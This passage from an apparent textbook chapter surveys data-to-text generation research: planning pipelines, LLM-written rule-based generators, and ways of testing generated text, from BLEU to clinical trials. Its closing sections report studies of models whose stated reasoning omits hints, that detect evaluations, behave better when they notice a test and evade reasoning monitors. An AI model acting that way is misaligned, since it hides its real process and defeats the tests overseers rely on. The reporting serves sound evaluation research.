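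The RotoWire experiments compared one template with a few models, while the E2E NLG Challenge compared 62 systems from 17 institutions. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) reports the results. The systems described restaurants from short inputs such as `name[Cotto], eatType[coffee shop], near[The Bakers]`. Crowd workers ranked 21 of the systems for naturalness without seeing the input, and for overall quality with the input shown. Other workers marked added and missing information, and a pattern-matching script checked for the same errors. The last two columns below give the workers' figure first and the script's second.

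| System | Method | Naturalness rank | Quality rank | Texts with added information | Texts with missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheff2 | Neural, no check on content | 1 | 20–21 | 12%, 6% | 65%, 94% |
| Slug | Neural, with a check | 2–3 | 1 | 9%, 5% | 18%, 8% |
| TGen | Neural, with a check | 4–8 | 3–6 | 8%, 5% | 24%, 18% |
| DANGNT | Rules | 5–8 | 3–5 | 9%, 0% | 17%, 12% |
| TUDA | Hand-written templates | 5–10 | 2–4 | 19%, 0% | 7%, 0% |
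| FORGe1 | Grammar | 18–19 | 10–14 | 12%, 0% | 23%, 8% |

Sheff2 came first for naturalness and tied for last on quality. Given a coffee shop called Clowns with a rating of 3 out of 5, it wrote "Clowns is a pub near All Bar One." A reader who hasn't seen the data would find nothing wrong with that sentence. Omission was the most common fault in most systems. The neural systems had partly learned it from their training texts, whose writers had not always mentioned every attribute.

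The check in Slug and TGen is a form of overgenerate and rank. The network writes several candidates, a second component identifies the attributes each one mentions, and the program penalizes candidates that don't match the input. The only neural systems without such a step were the five at the bottom of the quality ranking, though Dušek and colleagues caution that the systems also differed in other ways. The script's error counts and the workers' also disagree a good deal, most obviously on TUDA. Its templates varied so little that the script could easily recognize all their content, while nobody checked the workers' marks.

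### Putting the plan back

A check of this kind repairs the text after it is generated. *Step-by-Step* (Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan, 2019) instead uses ordinary code to decide the text's structure and a neural network only to word it. The paper uses WebNLG, a benchmark whose inputs are sets of up to seven facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The text has to state every fact in the set and nothing else.

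Even two facts leave many choices open. If John was born in London and works for IBM, a writer can start with John, London or IBM, and can use one sentence or two. Moryossef and colleagues count 12 possible structures. Their program works as follows:

1. List every way of dividing the facts among sentences, ordering them, and choosing which end of each relation to mention first.
2. Score each of these plans by its resemblance to the plans behind human texts, and keep the best.
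3. Give each sentence plan separately to a neural translation model, which turns it into English.
4. Put the full names back where the model has written a token for a person, place or thing.

The score is a product of probabilities estimated from the training texts. For instance, writers reversed the "manager" relation, as in "is managed by", 68% of the time, so a plan that reverses it scores higher. Other factors cover how writers split a given number of facts into sentences and which relations tend to follow each other.

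WebNLG contains no plans, so the researchers had to recover them from the texts. They located the names and sentence boundaries in each text, then looked for a plan with the same names in the same order. Matching the names also identifies the facts, since a pair of names almost always belongs to only one fact. The method worked for 76% of the texts.

Here is one of their plans for four facts about bionico, a Mexican dessert, with the sentences the network wrote:

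| Sentence plan | Output |
|---|---|
| Bionico: ingredient (granola), then course (dessert) | Bionico contains Granola and is served as a Dessert. |
| Bionico: region (Jalisco), then country (Mexico) | Bionico is a food found in the region of Jalisco, Mexico. |

Code builds the plan, so it contains every input fact exactly once. The network can still go wrong in the last step. In a follow-up paper, Moryossef, Dagan and Goldberg (2019), in *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation*, added a check. The network writes five versions of each sentence, and the program prefers one whose names match the plan's names in the same order. They counted what happened to 440 facts:

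| Outcome | End-to-end network | With a plan | With a plan and the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated correctly | 360 | 417 | 426 |
| Omitted | 41 | 6 | 0 |
| Stated with the wrong relation | 39 | 17 | 14 |
| Invented or repeated | 29 | 3 | 0 |

The plan accounted for most of the improvement, and the check removed the last nine omissions and additions. Fourteen wrong relations remained because the check compares only names and their order, which are the same in "John founded IBM" and "John works at IBM." Fluency hardly changed. Crowd workers had almost no preference between the plan-based and end-to-end texts. In a separate comparison, they slightly preferred human texts to the plan-based ones.

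In the original comparison, one annotator, the first author, judged the facts without knowing which system had written each text. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the plan from the effect of writing one sentence at a time, which reduces how much a network must process at once. The second limitation hardly matters to a developer, since dividing the work by sentence requires a plan.

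### Plans that a network learns

Listing every plan takes too long for large inputs, and even with seven facts it took about 250 seconds. Moryossef and colleagues trained a planner that took 0.0025 seconds and still guaranteed that every fact was in the plan. But the number of wrong relations rose from 14 to 30, apparently because the new plans were harder for the network to put into words.

Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues went further in *Neural data-to-text generation* (2019) and made nearly the whole pipeline neural. Separate networks ordered the facts, grouped them into sentences, chose the wording and chose how to refer to each entity. Rules then fixed the verb forms and articles. The researchers built both this pipeline and an end-to-end system twice, once with a GRU, which reads its input one token at a time, and once with a transformer, the kind of network behind today's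 language models. Raters scored the texts' fluency from 1 to 7, both for subjects that appeared in the training data and for new ones. Two of the researchers also checked 75 texts from each system for missing and extra facts.

| System | Fluency, familiar subjects | Fluency, new subjects | Texts stating every input fact | Texts with extra facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU pipeline | 5.51 | 4.91 | 67% | 1% |
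| GRU end-to-end | 5.40 | 3.45 | 47% | 41% |
| Transformer pipeline | 5.53 | 4.05 | 68% | 8% |
| Transformer end-to-end | 5.38 | 4.32 | 39% | 53% |
| Hand-written grammar | 5.43 | 5.51 | 91% | 0% |
| Human writers | 5.82 | 5.63 | 99% | 12% |

The pipelines hallucinated far less than the end-to-end networks. When the task was to describe Ace Wilder, a Swedish songwriter, one end-to-end network generated "Test pilot Elliot See was born in Dallas and died in St. Louis." The GRU pipeline generated "Ace Wilder, born in Sweden, performs as Songwriter", which is correct but leaves out the year of birth.

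Castro Ferreira and colleagues concluded that pipelines also handle new subjects better than end-to-end systems do. Human ratings clearly supported this for the GRU. With transformers, raters scored the end-to-end system slightly higher, but the difference was too small to mean much. The pipelines were also trained on texts that people had annotated with the correct result of each stage, so some of the improvement may be due to this extra information rather than to the division into stages.

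Most of the pipelines' omissions happened early. With the GRU, only 77% of the plans still contained every fact after the first stage, which just had to put the facts in order. If a learned planner drops a fact, no later stage will restore it. The hand-written grammar did best on every measure of content, but its developers had also prepared it for the subjects that were supposed to be new.

A planner for RotoWire must also select which records to mention. In *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018), Puduppully, Dong and Lapata trained a network to build a plan by choosing one record after another. The probability of a plan is the product of the probabilities of these choices, as with the tokens of a text. A second network generated the report from the plan. For training, they extracted plans from the human-written reports with a program like Wiseman's. They also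 tested each part of the system separately, which shows where the gains came from.

| Version | Claims that match the data | Facts that the human writer also chose | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 75.1% | 28.0% | 13.3 |
| With learned selection only | 80.6% | 28.6% | 13.5 |
| With learned planning only | 84.9% | 29.6% | 14.5 |
| With both | 87.5% | 33.5% | 16.2 |
| With a plan taken from the human report | 89.2% | 88.5% | 24.1 |
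| Template | 99.9% | 26.6% | 8.5 |

Planning helped accuracy more than selection did, and the two together helped most. The human plan, which was near-perfect, greatly improved the network's choice of facts but raised accuracy by less than two points. About one claim in ten was still scored as wrong. The extractor's own mistakes can't explain all of these errors, since the template scored 99.9% on the same measure, so the network still got some facts wrong even with a good plan.

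One of the system's reports shows another limit: it correctly gave two Boston players 18 and 17 points, but then said the rest of the team had scored seven. Boston scored 88, so the others had 53. The plan was a list of records from the table, and no record contains that sum. A classic pipeline would have calculated it in the data interpretation stage, before sentence planning. Three years later, *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning* (2021), by Puduppully and Lapata, still named numbers as the main source of errors on RotoWire, even with a better planner.

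### Does a plan still help a large language model?

Neural generators no longer make many of the errors that plans corrected in 2019. Van Miltenburg and Lin describe WebNLG in English as more or less solved. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) had experts check 100 WebNLG texts that Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, wrote from a prompt with the facts and no plan. Five percent of the texts contained a claim that the data didn't support, and 6% omitted something. For BART, a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned on the benchmark, the figures were 40% and 25%. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, so today's best models probably make even fewer mistakes. On short inputs like these, where the text must state everything, few errors remain for a plan to correct.

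These figures may overstate how faithful models are to their input data, because most WebNLG facts are true and a large model's training data probably includes them. Lango and Dušek also used test sets with invented names, and others with real names swapped to make the facts false. A language model judged whether each text added anything the input didn't support.

| Data | Llama 3.3: texts with additions | Rule-based program: texts with additions |
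|---|---|---|
| True facts | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| Invented names | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| Swapped names | 20.9% | 6.9% |

Llama had no trouble with unfamiliar people, but did much worse when the data contradicted what it had learned. The judge was also Llama 3.3, and the same false statements may have caused errors in its judgments. That would help explain why the rate doubled for the rule-based program, which has no learned knowledge for the data to contradict. The gap between 20.9% and 6.9% is still large.

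An outline wouldn't necessarily help here, because a model can change a fact that looks false whether it comes from an outline or a table. Replacing names with placeholders, an older technique, probably would help. Many entries in the E2E challenge did this with the restaurant's name and filled it in after the network had written the sentence, so nothing the network had learned about that restaurant could affect the wording.

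Longer and messier data are harder to describe accurately. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (2024), Kasner and Dušek gave small open models real weather forecasts, product specifications and ice hockey results, and found at least one error of meaning in more than 80% of the texts. Those models, with about seven billion parameters, are far behind current ones, but the task is much closer to what companies need. For such data, the useful part of the old pipeline may be the analysis that came before the plan. Reiter suggests using algorithms to find the patterns in the data and a neural model to express them. A present-day assistant that can run code could work out the 53 points by itself, if it runs the calculation instead of writing a plausible number.

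### Does the text follow the plan?

In a rule-based pipeline, the text follows the plan because the later stages receive nothing else. The data can affect the text only by way of the plan:

P(text | data) = sum over all plans of P(plan | data) × P(text | plan)

When a language model writes an outline and then an article, however, the data are normally still in its context, so it draws the text from P(text | data, plan). It can use a fact that the outline left out or ignore one that the outline contains.

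Neural pipelines already fell between the two cases. In Castro Ferreira and colleagues' pipelines, about 80% of the texts followed the decisions of the earlier stages. Puduppully's writing network worked from the plan alone, yet up to 15% of the facts in its reports were not in the plan. The network had learned from thousands of reports what usually comes next, and it sometimes produced that instead of following the plan.

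A developer can test whether a plan matters by changing it. Moryossef and colleagues gave their network many plans for the same facts. When a sentence included all the planned names, they were almost always in the planned order. For familiar subjects, 98.9% of sentences included all the names when the network used the best plans, compared with 93.6% when it used plans drawn from the top tenth. For new subjects, the figures were 66.7% and 41.3%. So the network followed plans well when they resembled those in its training data.

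Language models also plan without writing the plan down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Before it wrote any of the second line, features (patterns of activity that researchers can link to a concept) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green".

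That experiment is good evidence of a plan, because changing the planned word changed the words leading up to it. But the plan was only one word, less than a line ahead. The experiment doesn't show that the model has anything like a document plan for a basketball report, and finding even a one-word plan took specialized tools.

A model's written reasoning is much easier to read, but it may not describe the process that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum's rough size while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

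Several studies have tested the connection between a model's written reasoning and its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues slipped hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

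Written reasoning still has some value despite these results. A model can easily answer a multiple-choice question with a hint without writing out any steps, so the steps it does write may not contribute to the answer. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that harder tasks are different, because a model that needs written steps to solve a problem has to include that reasoning in its text. On such tasks, the models they tested could hide what they were doing only with considerable help.

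By the same argument, a developer probably learns little from an outline for a text of five facts, because the model could have written the text without it. An outline for a long report is more likely to shape the result. In either case, a developer who relies on the outline should compare the finished text with it, as Moryossef and colleagues' program did, or change the outline and see whether the text changes too.

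### Language models that write the rules

Another way to make sure that readable decisions govern the text is to have the language model write a rule-based generator, and then leave the model out when generating. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, did this for WebNLG with Llama 3. Their program goes through the training examples one by one. If its existing rules can't handle an example's combination of relations, it does the following:

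1. Show the model the facts and the human text, and ask for Python code that would produce the text and would also work with other names.
2. Run the code, and accept it as a rule if the output is within a few characters of the human text.
3. Otherwise, show the model the error and let it try again, up to twice.
4. If that fails, start afresh once, then give up on the example.

This produced 3,408 rules in just under seven hours. Having the model generate examples for further combinations added about 110,000 rules but barely changed the scores. When the finished generator has no rule for a whole input, it splits the input into parts it can handle.

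Lango and Dušek's successor system needs only the facts, with no human-written texts. Several copies of a language model take on the roles of a software team. One writes at least three test cases for each relation, another designs the program as a list of functions, and a third writes the functions one at a time. The system runs the program on the tests, and a language model judges whether each output reflects its input. If any test fails, another copy decides whether to rewrite particular functions or start again with a new design. This repeats until every test passes or the system reaches its limit on rounds. For WebNLG, it produced 16 programs, one for each subject area, averaging 168 lines.

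Experts checked 75 texts from each system in the first study and 100 in the second. Major hallucinations are unsupported facts, and minor ones are slips such as a misspelled name. The last column gives the time to generate the whole test set.

| System | Major hallucinations | Minor hallucinations | Omissions | Disfluent texts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | | | | |
| Rules written by Llama 3 | 13% | 4% | 8% | 13% | 3 s (CPU) |
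| Llama 3, prompted | 7% | 8% | 7% | 19% | 6,360 s (GPU) |
| BART, fine-tuned | 33% | 20% | 19% | 16% | 249 s (GPU) |
| **Second study** | | | | | |
| Programs written by GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 19% | 7 s (CPU) |
| Llama 3.3, prompted | 5% | 7% | 6% | 22% | 6,360 s (GPU) |
| BART, fine-tuned | 40% | 22% | 25% | 20% | 249 s (GPU) |

In the first study, the rules' output contained hallucinations more often than the output of the model that had written them. Warczyński and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 had put unsupported facts into some of its invented examples and then written rules to reproduce them. A mistake in a rule recurs whenever the rule applies, but a person has to correct it only once. A programmer repaired five such rules in an average of three minutes each.

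The second study found no additions in 100 of the programs' texts, which is impressive, but with a sample that small the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The model acting as judge found additions in 2.9% of the programs' texts across the full test set, though it makes mistakes. GPT-4.1 is also a stronger model than the Llama 3.3 in the comparison, so some of the difference may come from the choice of model. Experts found the programs' texts about as fluent as Llama's, but on one of the newer test sets the judge, itself Llama 3.3, rated 98% of Llama's texts grammatical and only 73% of the programs'.

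The programs are short enough to read. Lango and Dušek highlighted a word in each of 25 outputs and asked two software engineers to find the line of code that produced it. The engineers succeeded every time, in under ten seconds on average. They also fixed all the omissions the experts had found, nearly always within five minutes each. The first study's generator has about 113,000 rules, too many for anyone to maintain, so it is readable only in principle.

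Both methods work only in a narrow domain. Warczyński and colleagues' generator has no rules for relations missing from its training data, so it can only print their subject, relation and object in a row. The later programs accept new names and new combinations of relations, but only relations they were built for, and some of them failed on test sets that wrote dates in a different format. WebNLG also specifies exactly what each text should contain. To write RotoWire reports this way, someone would have to tell the software team which of the 628 records matter. Language models would then be writing code for the same decisions that TEXT made with schemas and BT-45 made with importance scores.

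## How can generated text be tested?

Language models wrote Lango and Dušek's generators, revising each program until it passed a set of tests. Developers have long tested hand-written generators in much the same way, because rules are a form of code. Some of these methods also work on neural models but support much weaker conclusions about them. A generator can pass every test and still produce texts that don't help their readers.

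### Testing rules

Reiter describes the usual methods. In a code review, people read the rules and look for mistakes. A test case pairs an input with the output it should produce. A unit test does this for one small part of the program, such as the function that turns the number 2 into "twice". In regression testing, developers rerun all the tests after every change to catch anything the change has broken.

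The faulty basketball template from Reiter's book shows how these methods support each other. Its verb should depend only on the margin, so a tester needs to check only the margins on either side of each boundary between verbs.

| Margin in points | Expected verb |
|---|---|
| 0 | tied |
| 1 and 4 | edged |
| 5 and 19 | defeated |
| 20 | destroyed |

Testing a draw once and each margin above zero twice, with each team as winner, makes 11 tests. The draw and team B's wins by 5 and 19 points expose the two faulty conditions. After correcting either one, the developer reruns the tests and uncovers another mistake.

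Eleven tests are enough only if someone has also read the code. If the template had a special rule for scores above 150, these tests could easily miss it, but a reviewer would see it and add a test for it.

### Many acceptable outputs

A generator that varies its wording has no single expected output. Given an Italian restaurant called Joe's that is moderately priced and family-friendly, it might use one sentence or two and mention the price first or last. Reiter recommends this procedure:

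1. Choose inputs that cover a wide range of situations, including unusual ones.
2. Run the generator at least 100 times on each input and collect the different outputs.
3. Have a person read them and remove any that are unacceptable.
4. Save the rest as the list of accepted outputs for that input.
5. If a later run produces a text that isn't on the list, have a person check it, then either add it or report a bug.

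In Reiter's example, ten runs produced four different texts about Joe's. He rejected "Joe's is an Italian family-friendly moderately priced restaurant" as too hard to read, but the final list of acceptable texts in the book's preprint still includes it. In a real test suite, such a mistake would be hard to notice because the test would pass whenever the program wrote the bad sentence.

A wording that the program chooses 1% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never appearing in a hundred runs, so testers will sometimes need the last step.

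Reiter has seen rule-based systems with over a million ways of expressing one paragraph. Five sentences with 16 variants each produce 16⁵ = 1,048,576 versions. A tester can't read them all, but can read the 5 × 16 = 80 sentences they are made of. Neighbouring sentences might still clash, for instance if a pronoun could refer to the wrong thing in the sentence before. Checking all 4 × 16² = 1,024 neighbouring pairs is tedious but possible. This shortcut depends on knowing that the program chooses each sentence separately, and it would miss a clash between the first sentence and the last.

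### Testing a black box

Nobody can review a language model's parameters the way they would review rules, and its texts don't come from a fixed set of parts. Testers mostly have to run the model and estimate how often it fails. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the solution of

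(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is about 0.001, or 0.1%. A model with that failure rate would produce 1,000 bad texts a day if it handled a million requests. Bringing the limit down to one in a million would take about three million clean runs, and someone would have to check every output. Reiter, writing in 2026, considers a medical model that gives harmful output in 0.1% of cases unacceptable.

The limit also applies only to inputs like those tested. If developers test a model on clearly written questions, the result may not hold for confused ones. Companies therefore also hire red teams, people who try to make a system misbehave. A red team can find failures that random sampling would almost certainly miss. But developers can't calculate a failure rate from a red team finding none, because its inputs are not a random sample of what users will type.

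The same arithmetic applies to a rule-based generator if developers only run it. Three thousand error-free reports from DrivingFeedback would also give a limit of 0.1% on the error rate. Reading the code gives a stronger guarantee, but the guarantee weakens as the code grows. The 113,000 rules that Llama 3 wrote for Warczyński and colleagues are too many for anyone to review.

### Correct letters that made no difference

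These tests check whether a text is what its designers wanted. Reiter distinguishes accuracy and fluency from utility, or whether the text is useful. Utility is usually the most expensive to test. The Aberdeen researchers tested the utility of STOP's letters to smokers, which the system tailored using rules that came largely from health professionals.

*Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters* (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001) reports the trial. The researchers wrote to 7,427 patients of six general practices in Aberdeen, and 2,553 smokers completed the questionnaire and took part. They were randomly assigned to receive a tailored letter, a standard letter, or only a note of thanks. The standard letter was essentially what STOP produced from a blank questionnaire, with some tidying by hand, so the two letters shared much of their text.

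Six months later, 154 people said they had stopped smoking, and saliva tests confirmed this for 89 of them. The researchers counted everyone else as still smoking, including people who hadn't replied.

| Group | Confirmed as having stopped | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored letter | 30 of 857 | 3.5% | 2.3% to 4.7% |
| Standard letter | 37 of 846 | 4.4% | 3.0% to 5.8% |
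| No letter | 22 of 850 | 2.6% | 1.5% to 3.7% |

By chance, the tailored group contained more heavy smokers, few of whom quit. But the groups ranked in the same order among light smokers, with quit rates of 4.3%, 4.9% and 2.7%, according to Reiter, Robertson and colleagues in *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*.

Some weaker tests would have made STOP look like a success. Among people who answered the follow-up questions, 64% of those sent the tailored letter remembered it and 29% had kept it, compared with 46% and 19% for the standard letter. Memory was a poor measure, though, since 21% of the people who had received no letter about smoking also "remembered" getting one. The tailored and standard groups did not differ significantly in how useful or relevant they found their letters.

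The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit from tailoring. Its figures are compatible with tailored letters being anywhere from 2.7 percentage points worse than standard ones to 1 point better. Lennox and colleagues designed the trial to detect an increase from 8% to 13%, but the actual rates were much lower. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.9 points at those rates would take more than 7,000 people in each group. Even the standard letter's advantage over no letter was not quite significant after adjustment for differences between the groups (p = 0.07).

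The trial took 20 months and cost about £75,000, but did not show what caused the result. Reiter and colleagues suggest four possibilities. Any letter from a doctor might help, regardless of its content. The questionnaire might have collected too little information, or the rules might have used it badly. Or the letters might have helped some smokers, such as heavy smokers, but too few for the trial to detect.

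Later evidence suggests that tailoring can make a difference. *Study protocol for iQuit in Practice* summarizes a Cochrane review of 25 trials with 28,189 participants, in which people who received tailored materials were 31% more likely to stop smoking. The evidence was strongest for tailored materials compared with none, but the review also suggested an advantage over standard materials. The fault may therefore have been in STOP's questionnaire or rules, but checking its letters against those rules could not have revealed it.

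### Summaries for intensive care

The experiment with BT-45, the BabyTalk program for neonatal intensive care, measured clinicians' decisions. In *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, Reiter, Gatt and colleagues describe how 35 doctors and nurses each worked through 24 sets of patient data, eight shown as graphs, eight as BT-45's summaries and eight as summaries written by people. For each set, they had three minutes to choose from 18 actions, which medical experts had classified as appropriate, inappropriate or neutral for that case.

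The score was the share of all the appropriate actions that a person chose, minus the share of all the inappropriate actions that they chose. In one case, four actions were appropriate, two were neutral and 12 were inappropriate. Someone who chose two appropriate actions and one inappropriate one would score 2/4 − 1/12, or about 0.42.

The mean score was 0.39 with human summaries, 0.34 with BT-45's and 0.33 with graphs. BT-45's summaries therefore worked about as well as the graphs the staff could otherwise have used, but not as well as human summaries. The results varied greatly between cases.

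| Main action needed | Human summary | BT-45 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Extubate (remove the breathing tube) | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Adjust CPAP (breathing support) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |

BT-45 did about as well as the human writers or better for five of the eight actions. It did worst when the equipment needed attention, because it gave false readings little importance. If the researchers had chosen only cases with working sensors, they would have missed this weakness.

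The scoring also did not reflect how much harm each mistake does. In the case with four appropriate actions, failing to comfort the baby lowered the score by 0.25, while ordering an unnecessary blood transfusion lowered it by only 0.08. The score was therefore reasonable for comparing average performance but not for judging safety.

Staff also made these decisions without seeing the baby. Reiter recalls that the project's psychologists wanted controlled experiments like this one, while the doctors trusted only tests on the ward, and the project did both. Nurses tried a related program, BT-Nurse, while caring for real patients. A research nurse screened every report before the nurses saw it, because a misleading one could have affected a baby's care.

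### Scores and error counts

Developers can't run a clinical trial after every change, so most researchers used cheaper tests. For many years the most popular was BLEU, which compares a generated text with a reference text written by a human. It mainly measures how many of the generated text's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. If the reference is "It will be windy on the weekend," for example, a generated text gets credit for containing "windy" or "on the weekend."

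| Generated sentence | Words found in the reference | Word pairs found in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| It will be very windy on Sunday | 5 of 7 | 3 of 6 |
| It will not be windy on the weekend | 7 of 8 | 5 of 7 |

The sentence about Sunday is Reiter's example. The other sentence contradicts the reference but scores higher on both measures, and it would also do better on the longer sequences that BLEU counts.

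Such a score might still be useful if it usually ranked systems as people do. Reiter reviewed 34 papers published before July 2017 that had tested this, with 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgements. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The average was above 0.7 only for comparing whole machine translation systems, BLEU's original purpose. It was lower for individual translations and for natural language generation, and some correlations were negative.

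Reiter had a commercial reason to dislike BLEU, which tends to underrate rule-based systems. On RotoWire, for example, it scored the neural reports higher than the far more accurate template reports. But machine translation studies by Kocmi and others and by Freitag and others, which Reiter cites, also found that BLEU matched human judgments less closely than newer metrics did.

Human error counts can also be unreliable. One study had crowdworkers count the content errors in human-written basketball reports and found an average of 0.07 errors per four sentences. A replication found 0.66. Another found 1.52 with crowdworkers and 0.06 with in-house readers. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, although the studies were all supposed to measure the same thing.

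Craig Thomson and Reiter developed a stricter method. Annotators mark each error, classify it and, if possible, correct it. The categories are wrong numbers, wrong names, wrong words, misleading context, uncheckable statements, and other errors. In one generated basketball report, annotators marked 12 errors in five sentences. The report said that Marc Gasol had led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". Thomas played for the other team. The sentence doesn't name his team, but readers would conclude that he played for the Grizzlies.

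With this method, annotators found about 0.5 errors per four sentences in the human-written reports. They had passed a screening test, and a group of seven worked on such tasks for two years. This screening and experience make their figure more believable than the crowdworkers', but few projects can afford such annotators.

A program can do some of this work by looking up each name and number in the input, as Wiseman and colleagues' program did. Whether it finds a mistake depends on what it compares. In 2023, ChatGPT turned weather data with a maximum wind speed of 12 miles per hour into a forecast of up to 12 kilometres per hour. The real speed was about 19 km/h, and some work on oil rigs is safe only below 16 km/h, so the forecast made dangerous conditions look safe. A program that looked only for the number 12 would accept this forecast. One that also compared units would catch the error,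 but it would still miss the implication about Isaiah Thomas's team.

### Language models as judges

Researchers now often have one language model judge another's texts. Reiter explains that generated texts are sometimes as good as human ones or better, and similarity to a human text then means little. Detecting the remaining problems, such as false claims and omissions, requires a judge that considers meaning. He finds that models do this well in some cases and badly in others, and that many researchers don't check how well it works in theirs.

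GEMBA-MQM, an early success, is a prompt with three worked examples that asks GPT-4 to mark and classify errors in translations. The resulting rankings usually matched professional translators' judgments about which of two systems was better. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between two chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

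They also found that judges could favour longer answers, or whichever answer came first. Developers can correct for order by asking twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Reiter's students found that GPT rated its own texts above other models' texts that people considered equally good.

Newer judges are probably better, but rare failures cause trouble even for a very good one. Suppose 0.1% of texts are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. For 100,000 texts, the results would be:

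| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 |

About one flag in 12 is correct. A developer who counted every flag as a failure would estimate the failure rate at 1.1%, eleven times the true figure. The judge is still useful, because a person can read 1,089 texts instead of 100,000. But ten harmful texts remain among the unflagged ones, and people would have to read a large sample of those too to find out how many the judge misses.

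### Testing with real users

In 1990, none of the 25 papers at the main conference on language generation tested a hypothesis with numbers. By 2026, researchers expected such tests but mostly ran them on fixed sets of inputs. Reiter expects more evaluations over the next ten years to measure worst-case behaviour, safety and effects on real users.

His main example is a randomized study by Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever source they liked. Given the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition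 in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

The models could identify most of the conditions, but users often didn't name them in their final answers. People left out symptoms or misunderstood replies. Tests in which another language model played the patient did not predict this failure. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting missing details from users. The participants were not really ill, so patients might behave differently. Even so, the gap is too large to assume that a good score on medical questions means good advice in practice.

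A harmless-looking reply can be dangerous if the user misinterprets it. In a 2018 study by Bickmore and others, a user who said he was taking the painkiller OxyContin asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, how many drinks he could have that night. Siri misunderstood and set an alarm for 10 p.m. The user concluded that he could drink until then, which could have killed him. Someone who checked Siri's reply without hearing the user's next remark would probably have noticed only that it was irrelevant.

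Studies of real use can be less expensive than the STOP trial. Researchers tested Babylon's generator of consultation notes using data that the system collected anyway. They measured how long 20 doctors took to correct generated notes during real work, and compared this with the time the same doctors had previously spent writing notes themselves. Correcting took 9% less time. Because the study did not use random assignment, some of the difference could have come from changes in the consultations.

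### When the system can recognize a test

All of these methods assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in normal use. This assumption is safe for a rule-based generator. STOP had no way to represent being in a clinical trial. A programmer could add a rule that detects tests, but a code review would find it.

A language model can often pick up signs of a test from its input, such as an implausible story or a question in the style of a benchmark. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a system card, a report on the model's behavior in testing. According to the card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and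 Sol* (2026), the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test, which can distort the results. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. They altered the models' written reasoning to raise or lower their awareness of being tested. Raising it reduced covert actions, and lowering it increased them.

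This undermines the calculation for 3,000 clean runs. If a model behaves well because it recognizes the test, the limit of 0.1% applies only to situations it recognizes as tests, and more runs of the same kind won't help. Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on real conversations, but they can't be sure that the model won't notice a remaining difference. They can also monitor the model in actual use, as Reiter recommends for safety. Monitoring doesn't require imitating real use, but it may detect a failure only after the text has reached a user.

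## How is a faulty output traced to its cause and fixed?

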